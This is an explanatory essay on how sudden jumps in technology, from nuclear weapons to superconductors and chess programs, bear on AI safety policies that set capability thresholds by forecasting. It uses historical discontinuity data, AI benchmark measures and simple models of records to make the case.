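# Sudden jumps in scientific progress and AI capability, and what they do to risk thresholds based on forecasts

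## What counts as a jump, and what a forecast-based threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which a policy requires new safeguards or a halt. For example, the model might know enough biology to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, or program well enough to do an AI company's research without help. Several companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies, and some legislators have put related ones into law. Safeguards take time to build and test, so whoever sets a threshold usually needs to forecast how soon a model will reach it and which signs will show that it is close. Most of these forecasts extend a past trend.

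Extending a trend works well while progress is regular. Technology has improved steadily for long stretches, but sometimes decades of progress have arrived at once. Researchers disagree about which pattern AI will follow, partly because people use the word "sudden" for quite different events.

### Level jumps, trend breaks and smooth crossings

A level jump is a one-off gain much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. The old rate of progress may resume afterwards. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, may be an example. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of historical case studies by a research group concerned with the future of AI, puts the ship's size about 400 years ahead of the trend in large warships.

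A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a level jump. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, had both a trend break and a level jump. A compound discovered in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Land speed records had a trend break without a level jump. The yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts found no single record that came ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones. A forecaster can often adjust for a level jump by moving the old line up and keeping its slope, but after a trend break the old slope is wrong, and the error grows the further ahead one forecasts.

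Steady progress can also surprise people when it passes a level they care about. Computer chess is the standard example. Chess players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points (one for a win, half for a draw). A player rated *d* points higher has an expected share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 100 gives 64%. According to *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), the best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and the graph stayed close to a straight line for more than thirty years.

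A grandmaster rated 250 Elo points above the best program can expect to score 81% of the points under the formula. If programs gain 50 Elo points a year, the two are level after five years, and after ten the grandmaster can expect 19%. Actual matches went much the same way. Human players took 23½ of 36 points from the programs in the Harvard Cup of 1995. Stronger human players took 7½ of 24 points from different programs in two team matches at Bilbao in 2004 and 2005. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005.

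The whole climb took much longer than that decade. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from beginner's strength, in 1957, to a rating above that of any human, in 2006. The contest between grandmasters and machines was short because a player's expected share of the points follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when the players' ratings are far apart and steep when they are close. People could see the change coming years ahead from the ratings, but the results of matches against grandmasters showed only machines losing for decades and then winning almost everything.

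### How historians size a jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, its term for a level jump, in years of progress at the earlier rate. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes to this:

discontinuity = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last record

Suppose the best battery stores 200 units of energy per kilogram and the record has been rising by 4 units a year. Four years after the last record, a laboratory reaches 320. The gain of 120 units equals 30 years of progress at the earlier rate, but four years have passed, so the new battery is a 26-year discontinuity. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. If the quantity usually doubles every ten years, an eightfold gain equals 30 years of progress. AI Impacts notes discontinuities of more than ten years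 and classes those of 100 years or more as large. A researcher then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful, and AI Impacts calls only the cases that pass "robust".

Two features of this measure matter for safety policy. First, because of the subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth in one day counts as no discontinuity. That is reasonable for a historian asking whether technology ran ahead of its trend, but a regulator who has to be ready on the day would find the burst as abrupt as any other. Second, the measure counts years of progress at the field's past rate, so a jump of a given number of years is larger in a faster field. The top rating on the Swedish list that tracks chess programs rose from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 a year later. At the average rate since 1984, about 57 points a year, that is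 more than five years of progress in one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records it as a four-year discontinuity, partly due to faster computers that the testers introduced at the same time. It finds no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, so chess progress was smooth by the historical standard. Yet a safeguard that took a year to build and test would still have come too late for the 2008 jump.

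The measure is also slow to detect a trend break. A single point above the line could be a level jump or the start of faster growth, so AI Impacts generally waits for two surprising gains in a row before it starts a new trend.

### How the choice of scale makes or removes a jump

AI Impacts reports two figures, both correct, for how far the Eiffel Tower was ahead of its time. It was about 10,000 years ahead when compared with the tallest structures ever built, because that record had risen so slowly since the pyramids that almost any gain equaled thousands of years of progress at the previous rate. It was 54 years ahead when compared with the tallest structures still standing.

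The choice of trend curve matters as much. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster than any exponential. Across two measures of size, the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 show seventeen smaller discontinuities against the usual linear or exponential trends, but none of more than ten years against a hyperbolic one.

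A logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same distance, is the most common source of trouble in deciding what counts as a jump. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. Its graph on a logarithmic scale is a straight line, and no year stands out. But the twelfth doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, equals eleven years of progress at the average yearly gain up to then. It counts as a ten-year discontinuity, and each later doubling counts for more, although the process has not changed.

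The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in the Princeton CITP post that anyone can turn a measure that grows linearly into one that grows exponentially, or the reverse. An exponentiated Elo rating, for example, predicts the same results as the ordinary one. Felten thought the ordinary rating was more natural because chess officials had long used it to divide human players into classes of equal width. A reader replied that players can only be ranked from worse to better, so growth rates on any such scale are arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but said it was not right for tasks with an obvious measure of their own, such as the share of images that a program labels wrongly.

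Forecasting isn't hopeless despite the reader's objection, but rescaling of this kind can change the day on which a model is predicted to pass a fixed level. It doesn't change the actual day, or which of two models is better. Suppose a measure of ability has doubled every year for four years, from 1 to 16, and danger begins at 100. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first and last points expects the measure to reach 100 in about 22 more years, while one who expects the doublings to continue predicts less than three.

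### Three measures of AI models

Dangerous capabilities have no agreed unit of measurement, and testing for them directly is slow and expensive. Forecasters therefore use other measures, mainly pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. A base model is a language model after the first and usually largest stage of its training, before developers shape it into an assistant. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.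 The loss is precise, takes little computation, and covers the whole range from poor models to excellent ones, but it doesn't measure which tasks a model can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it stops being useful within months or years, once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same type of S-shaped curve used in chess ratings. With α at 1, a model two units below the difficulty scores 12%, a model at the difficulty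 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. Ho and colleagues found the values that together best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The method also treats ability as a single number, though they say it is not one. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The size of a unit also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so the index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another.

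The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the researchers, describes the procedure. People with suitable expertise attempt a range of tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length, which limits the effect of a few very slow attempts. For some tasks, METR only estimates the length. Picking out which of several files probably holds a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internals takes about eight hours. Models succeed at most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, and METR estimates the length at which a model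 succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, that was 4 hours and 50 minutes of human working time, which is not how long the model ran. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate is well below what an employer would call reliable.

The same progress can look very different on these measures. Ho and colleagues found that a one-unit increase on their capability scale corresponds to a time horizon roughly 40 times as long. A linear rise in the ECI therefore means an exponential rise in the time horizon, and we can't determine from either graph whether AI is "really" accelerating.

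### Three places where a forecast enters

A forecast-based threshold protects only if a prediction is right, either about when models will reach a given capability level or about which measurable quantity will indicate it. A threshold depends very little on prediction if the safeguards already exist and the rule applies as soon as a sound test finds the dangerous ability itself. Otherwise, it can depend on a forecast in any of three ways.

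A forecast-based threshold can be a date. For example, a developer might expect models to reach the dangerous level in two years and know that the safeguards will take eighteen months to prepare, so it plans to start work on them in six months. If models reach that level after one year, the safeguards will be a year late.

A threshold can be set on a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than dangerous ability and stands in for it. The simplest example is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. A rule might apply to every model above a certain amount, on the assumption that models below it will stay harmless. That assumption is a forecast, though it is easy to overlook because it has no date, and a better training method can make it false without anyone using more compute. Pretraining loss, the ECI and the time horizon can also serve as proxies, each with its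 own assumption about how the number relates to harm.

Or it can be a safety buffer, the gap between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. Its proper size depends on how fast models improve. Say they gain 2 points a month on some test of ability, the developer runs the test every three months, and the safeguards have a lead time of nine. In the worst case a model passes the trigger the day after a test. Three months go by before anyone notices and nine more before the safeguards are ready, and if development continues meanwhile, models gain 24 points. In general:

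buffer ≥ rate of progress × (time between tests + lead time)

The rate in this formula is a forecast. If the actual rate is double the forecast, a 24-point buffer lasts six months instead of the twelve the developer needs. A level jump of 24 points between two tests uses up the whole buffer at once.

Evaluating a forecast-based threshold means asking how wrong the forecast could be and whether the policy would still work if it were that wrong. An error of five years does no harm if the safeguards are already in place, but an error of three months can make a policy fail if it has only a two-month margin.

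## The historical record: technologies that jumped and technologies that improved smoothly

History can show how often extrapolation has failed in other fields and what the failures looked like, but not when an AI model will reach a dangerous level. AI Impacts ran the study behind the *Great Eastern* and Eiffel Tower figures above to learn how easy large jumps are to find. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. These came from their own knowledge, questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, image searches for graphs with a sudden rise, and a public bounty, which Discover magazine put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then looked for historical data on something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and left out many suggestions for which they found none. They ended up with 38 trends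 in about 21 areas of technology.

Sixty-three events put at least one of these 38 trends ten years or more ahead of its earlier course. AI Impacts judged that ten of them clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The other 53 were smaller, or the trend was too patchy to be sure where it had been heading. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the researchers, counts five of the 53 as clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years and the other 48 as unclear. Eighteen of the trends had no jump of ten years or more.

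| Event | What it advanced | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
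| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

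The list depends on many judgements about old data. Grace expected mistakes in the details, but would have been surprised to see more than three events added to or removed from the list.

### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten events were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic, and two of those show how steady progress can produce a jump. Improvements in a vehicle's speed don't affect the record for crossing an ocean until the vehicle can make the crossing, and then they all show up at once. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too small a jump for AI Impacts to note. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. When one finally crossed non-stop in 1919, after sixteen years of improvement, it was about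 four times as fast as the fastest liner.

The missile had to beat the transatlantic speed record by a wide margin because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, and needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest Atlantic crossing. The fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' record had a speed of 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and physics determines how far a missile can travel at a given speed. A forecaster who looked only at the transatlantic record would have had no sign of it.

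Some of the other jumps needed little new knowledge. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Its cargo holds were never full, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and its purpose was to frighten people. Engineers might have been able to build it years earlier if anyone had wanted it. In cases like these, the trend reflected what people chose to pay for, so the jump came when someone with money made an unusual choice.

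That may be why jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures close to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features account for 73 of the 88 departures of ten years or more. (One event can disturb several trends, so there are more departures than events.) The six trends that tracked a product's main purpose account for only two, both smaller than a century. This is mildly reassuring about AI, since developers work hard on general usefulness and might improve it steadily. But dangerous skills may behave more like product features. Developers don't train commercial models mainly to help people make viruses, and skills they aren't aiming at could improve less regularly.

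Fifteen of the trends also had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The brightest artificial light, for example, had been improving by around half a percent a year until about 1943, when explosive flashes of argon gas set a new record. Over the next 65 years it improved by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. By contrast, five record-breaking pyramids in about a century raised the tallest structure to 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A forecaster who sees a jump therefore has good reason to doubt that the old rate of progress will continue, but can't infer the new rate from the jump.

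Grace found that trends that had looked consistently linear or exponential were about half as likely to contain a jump as trends whose shape kept changing. This is partly circular, because a jump itself makes a trend less regular.

### Nuclear weapons

The largest clear jump on the list is in the energy of explosives. The usual measure, relative effectiveness, is the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of mass of the explosive. Between gunpowder, around the year 800, and the best chemical explosive of 1942, relative effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to about 2. That is two doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 571 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. Getting there from 2 takes a little over eleven doublings, or roughly 6,400 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses more exact figures, puts the jump at around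 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. Progress stayed fast after the jump. By 1960, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best weapon was 5 million times as potent as TNT, another thousandfold gain in fifteen years.

AI Impacts thinks explosive power jumped with nuclear weapons mainly because they draw on the forces inside the nucleus. These involve vastly more energy than chemical explosives release by rearranging the electrons around atoms, and there was nothing in between for engineers to improve step by step. People often attribute the jump instead to the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others once enough material is in one place.

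Scientists had known about that energy for decades. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy, who wrote during the First World War that radioactive elements gave off nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had previously obtained from the same weight of matter. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons put the energy in radium at 2.5 million times that of TNT. People could use these figures to estimate how powerful a nuclear weapon might be far better than they could from the record of chemical explosives, but not to predict when anyone would build one or whether it was possible.

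The leading experts were mostly pessimistic on that question until shortly before the discovery. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who looked for power in the transformation of atoms were deluding themselves. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the talk in *Nature*, calls such hopes "the merest moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford limited the claim to the means and knowledge then available.

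With that limit, the claim was sound. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing protons at them. Only about one proton in a hundred million had any effect, and a successful hit on a lithium atom released about 17 million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for single particles. If each proton started with one million electronvolts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as the atoms released. No plausible improvement in aim or equipment would have closed that gap soon.

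The American physicist Isidor Rabi and two well-known chemists agreed with Rutherford. Late in 1934 a newspaper reported that Albert Einstein had called the effort fruitless. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington wrote in 1935 that practical use of nuclear energy was an idle dream. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed.

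Ernest Lawrence, who had invented a particle accelerator, thought that releasing nuclear energy only required better aim. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that the problem would be solved if somebody found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more neutrons. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the same idea and took it furthest. In *England 1933*, a draft chapter of recollections, Szilard describes thinking of a nuclear chain reaction while walking through London and pondering Rutherford's remark. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article dates this to the day after Rutherford's talk. Szilard applied for patents in 1934 and assigned the central one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

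But Szilard didn't know which element would work. By the end of 1938 beryllium and indium had both failed, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The barium came from uranium atoms that had split. About a month later Szilard cabled London to disregard the letter.

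Opinion changed within weeks. Badash and colleagues report that Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific head of the American bomb project, "proved" that fission was impossible when he heard the news, saw the evidence a few hours later, and was soon talking about bombs. By April, experiments had shown that each fission releases two or more neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier explosives would have had no warning, while a physicist who read the papers of early 1939 had several years, at least until wartime secrecy began. Landau and Szilard had already identified the right quantity to watch, the number of neutrons released for each one absorbed. But there was no trend to extrapolate, because nobody knew of a suitable reaction until Hahn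 and Strassmann found one by accident.

### The superconductor YBCO

The record temperature for superconductivity jumped without a war or a giant budget. From 1911, when physicists discovered superconductivity in mercury, to 1986, the record rose from 4.2 kelvin (about 4 degrees above absolute zero) to 35 kelvin, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 the compound YBa₂Cu₃O₇, or YBCO, raised it to 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin equals about 141 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* subtracts the one year that had passed to get the 140-year jump mentioned earlier.

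A policy could have used 77 kelvin as a threshold for superconductors. Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at that temperature, so a superconductor that works above it is much easier to use. At the end of 1986 the record was 42 kelvin below this threshold. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected the record to reach it in about a hundred years, but it took about one.

The theory of the time also gave little reason to expect a jump. Physicists had understood the standard explanation of superconductivity, published in 1957, to rule out the effect above about 30 kelvin. The 1986 record of 35 kelvin was therefore a warning of sorts. It was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but it was above the supposed limit and came from a ceramic, a class of material in which nobody had expected superconductivity. A physicist had more reason to be alarmed than someone who looked only at the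 graph. Even so, there was only about a year to act on the warning, and the record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988.

### How common jumps are

About a third of AI Impacts' trends (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. That figure is bound to overstate the chance that a technology will jump, because AI Impacts asked for sudden cases and paid for them. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper limit.

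Many of the suggestions, however, turned out not to be jumps, so a reputation for suddenness was a poor guide. For example, the researchers found no jump in American deaths from syphilis with penicillin, partly because the earlier drug had worked about as well, although it was very unpleasant to take. They also found jumps that they hadn't been looking for. Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed at the start, though still not very common.

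Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read briefly about each one, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, or 24% of the full list. Sempere guessed that a more thorough study would confirm a third of those 12 under AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

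Neither end of that range is very firm. The upper figure is one person's quick judgement, and Sempere warned that someone interested in sudden progress might see too much of it. The lower figure depends on the guess of one third. An AI Impacts researcher roughly checked that guess against seven technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump and that AI Impacts had also studied. AI Impacts had confirmed three of them, which would raise the lower figure from 8% to about 10%, but seven cases are very few. The researcher also pointed out that some entries were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, and one may jump while the rest do not.

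Planning also requires a rate per year. AI Impacts found that clear jumps equal to more than a century of progress occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year in any one trend, and Sempere's estimates are about the same. At that rate, a single trend has a 0.5% chance of such a jump in five years, and the chance of at least one among a hundred independent trends is about 39% over the same period. The rate is uncertain because AI Impacts' data include ancient centuries with hardly any observations. The rate also excludes smaller jumps, which are much more common and can still matter to a policy, as the chess programs' gain in 2008 could.

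In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-labelling contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to the method, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, so AI Impacts doesn't count it as a discontinuity. But the contest had been running for only two years, which is hardly long enough to establish a trend, and AlexNet's gain was larger than all the progress the contest had recorded until then.

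### Steps in 1.74 million electronic components

Larger samples avoid some of these problems, because nobody picks the cases for being famous. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1,739,040 product records from the catalogues of two electronic parts distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They first chose 29 capabilities to study in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the top 1% of products exceeded, and defined the frontier as the best such level so far. They counted a year as an advance if the frontier rose by a factor of more than about 1.26.

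Advances of that size came in 63 episodes, or unbroken runs of years with an advance, and 49 of these episodes (77.8%) lasted a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with the 33% expected if progress were perfectly even.

The method itself produces some of this pattern. Yearly data can't show whether an advance came from one product or from a dozen small steps, and where a year is missing from the data, several years of progress can look like one year's. The cut-off also hides slow, steady improvement. A capability that grows by 20% every year improves more than sixfold in ten years without any year counting as an advance. If growth alternates between 22% and 30%, every second year becomes a one-year episode, although progress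 is nearly even. The share of one-year episodes stayed between 72% and 83% for cut-offs between factors of about 1.12 and 2, but all of those cut-offs hide steady growth that falls below them.

The other figure, 79.3%, has a different weakness, which is that a few odd products can make smooth growth look like a jump. Suppose that a capability really grows by 10% a year, from 100 to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161, but that a few odd products push the third year's reading up to 150. Because the frontier can't fall, it goes 100, 110, 150, 150, 150, 161. That looks like a sudden advance followed by two years of standstill, with the first year supplying the whole three-year gain. Picking periods that begin with an advance makes the sample more likely to include such accidents. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that a proper test would compare the data with a model of smooth progress, which they haven't done.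 A figure as high as 79.3% still suggests that many of the gains were concentrated, but we don't know how much of it would survive that test.

Older research supports this. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's summary, Sood and Tellis (2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that they improved in steps, with long periods of little improvement in between. Many people had expected each technology to follow a single S-shaped curve. Yin and Wang (2026) also study records, but they count attempts, while the other studies count years.

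M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested whether anyone could have predicted the steps, this time with 204 capabilities. They trained a statistical model to estimate the chance that a capability would advance in a given year, using only data from earlier years. One version used four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent growth and the time since the last advance. A second version added twenty facts about the market, including the number of competing manufacturers and how the ordinary products were changing. If markets push technology in the directions buyers want, the added facts should have improved the estimates.

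Adding market data made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each version by how often it ranked a capability that was about to advance above one that wasn't, where guessing would score 50%. The market data lowered the score by an average of 4 percentage points, and lowered it in 15 of the 19 years tested. The version with market data was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 30% to 40% chance, the advance happened 10% of the time.

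The simpler version also predicted poorly. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an advance, 0 for none), was 0.0980, and lower is better. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, about 11%. Forecasting that same 11% every time would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than the model, though nobody could have known the exact average beforehand. There was also no reliable evidence that a capability became more likely to advance after a long wait. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no price or sales figures, which might have helped. From the data they had, a buyer could have learned roughly how often components improve by a quarter or more, but very little about which ones would do so next year.

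### Smooth trends and why costs may be steadier

Many trends had no large jumps. AI Impacts tracked the amount of information that communication lines could carry, multiplied by the distance they carried it, from 1840 to 2015. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, even as telegraph wires gave way to telephone cables and then to optical fibre. The energy of particle accelerators also rose without such a jump, through several changes of design.

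Whether a technology seems to have jumped depends largely on the measure. The telegraph cable of 1858 was the largest jump in transatlantic message speed that AI Impacts found, but only for short messages. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Nuclear weapons show the same contrast between performance and cost. AI Impacts estimates that in 2014 dollars each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is shared among the first nine. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same explosive power cost about $5,600. The prices for chemical explosives leave out the casing and the fuse, which slightly biases the comparison against the bomb. Even so, these figures show no jump in explosive power per dollar. The cost later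 fell quickly. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that for each person killed, nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and about a tenth as much by 1950.

The best-known evidence on costs is from Nagy and colleagues (2013), who collected the cost and production histories of 62 technologies. They tested six formulas by using data up to a past date to predict later costs, then comparing the predictions with the actual costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. A version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. Such forecasts can still be badly wrong for a single technology, and Farmer and Lafond have measured how the errors grow with time. The sample may also be biased toward smooth progress, the opposite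 of AI Impacts' collection, because long price records exist mainly for products that sold for decades.

Unit costs should move more smoothly than records, for several reasons. The simplest is that one exceptional object can set a record, while a product's cost is the sum of the costs of many parts and processes. If a part that makes up a tenth of the cost suddenly becomes ten times cheaper, the product becomes only 9% cheaper. Dividing performance by cost also removes jumps that came from spending more, like the *Great Eastern*.

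New methods tend to enter the market gradually as well. Suppose the usual way of making something costs $20, and a new way costs $100 but halves in cost every two years. Few people will use the new way until it also costs about $20, which takes between four and five years. From then on the market price falls faster than before, but it never drops suddenly. A performance record can jump, however, because the first copy of a new invention can beat every earlier invention, no matter how much that copy cost.

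AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that people care a great deal about cost, so they look hard for improvements and can usually find plenty of small ones. It suggests that forecasters could avoid surprises by looking for measures that don't change abruptly. That is good advice if they can find such a measure in time. Among dozens of possible measures, at least one nearly always turns out to have stayed smooth, but a regulator has to choose one before the event, and it has to track the danger.

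Cost is a useful guide to some dangers, because few people can use a harmful ability that is very expensive. A steady price curve could help predict when many more will be able to afford it. But most capability thresholds concern what the best model can do at any price. In 1945, the cost of explosives would have been a misleading guide to the danger, because the first nuclear weapons cost more than the same power in TNT, yet a single aircraft could carry one.

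## Models of research: why discoveries come in bursts, and when the sum looks smooth

M'Hamdi and Jeong could hardly predict which components would improve next, which is unsurprising if discovery depends largely on luck. Several simple models treat research as a series of random attempts. Together, they can explain both long waits for single discoveries and steady growth in whole economies.

### Records and repeated attempts

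Imagine researchers who make one attempt after another at the same problem. The quality of each attempt is a random draw from a fixed distribution and doesn't depend on earlier attempts. A record is an attempt that beats every earlier one on the same measure. The tenth attempt sets a record if it is the best of the ten, and since each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, the chance is 1 in 10. In general, attempt *n* sets a record with probability 1/*n*. As *A record-driven growth process* (2008) explains, this holds whatever the distribution looks like, and regardless of which other attempts set records. Adding up the probabilities gives

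expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

This comes to 5.2 records in 100 attempts, 7.5 in 1,000 and 14.4 in a million. Each tenfold increase in total effort adds only about 2.3 records.

The waits between records are very uneven. The chance that attempt *k* fails to set a record is (*k* − 1)/*k*. After *n* attempts, the chance that none of the next *w* sets a record is the product of these chances, which simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *w*). After 1,000 attempts, there is a 50% chance that the next record takes more than another 1,000, and a 10% chance that it takes more than another 9,000. This distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that very long waits are far more common than under a bell curve. The average wait is infinite, a result that *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* also derives for temperature records. According to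 *Breaking records in the evolutionary race*, an argument from the average wait led two biologists to conclude wrongly that the number of records grows as log₂ *n* instead of ln *n*, which is 44% too many.

The opposite assumption is that everyone copies the best solution so far, and each attempt has a fixed chance of improving it. If that chance is 1%, researchers can expect 10 records in 1,000 attempts and 100 in 10,000, so records grow in proportion to *n*. The average wait for a new record is 100 attempts, even after 500 failures in a row. Extrapolating the past rate of records would work well under this assumption but would predict far too many records under fixed draws.

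### Bursts in 6.8 million attempts

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, compared both assumptions with about 6.8 million real attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains. Four domains are scientific: superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks and contests in computational biomedicine. Three are online contests in data science and programming. The other two are Formula 1 lap speeds and laboratory experiments in which chains of people took turns improving a wheel. About 85% of the attempts come from Kaggle, a website for data science contests, but Yin and Wang looked for the same patterns in each domain separately. There are far fewer AI data, with 10,439 results on 385 tasks, or about 27 per task.

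They found three regularities. First, waits between records were heavy-tailed, so most attempts fell within a few long periods without a record. Draws from a fixed distribution would produce that too. Second, records accumulated faster than ln *n* but more slowly than *n*, so neither simple assumption fits. Third, the more attempts people had made at a task since its last record, the more they were likely to make before the next one, and another record was more likely soon after a recent one.

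Some of the third pattern could come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. If half of all contests are hard to improve on throughout, long waits will tend to follow long waits, even if past waits don't affect future ones within any one contest. Either way, for a forecaster who doesn't know which kind of task lies ahead, a long wait suggests more waiting to come.

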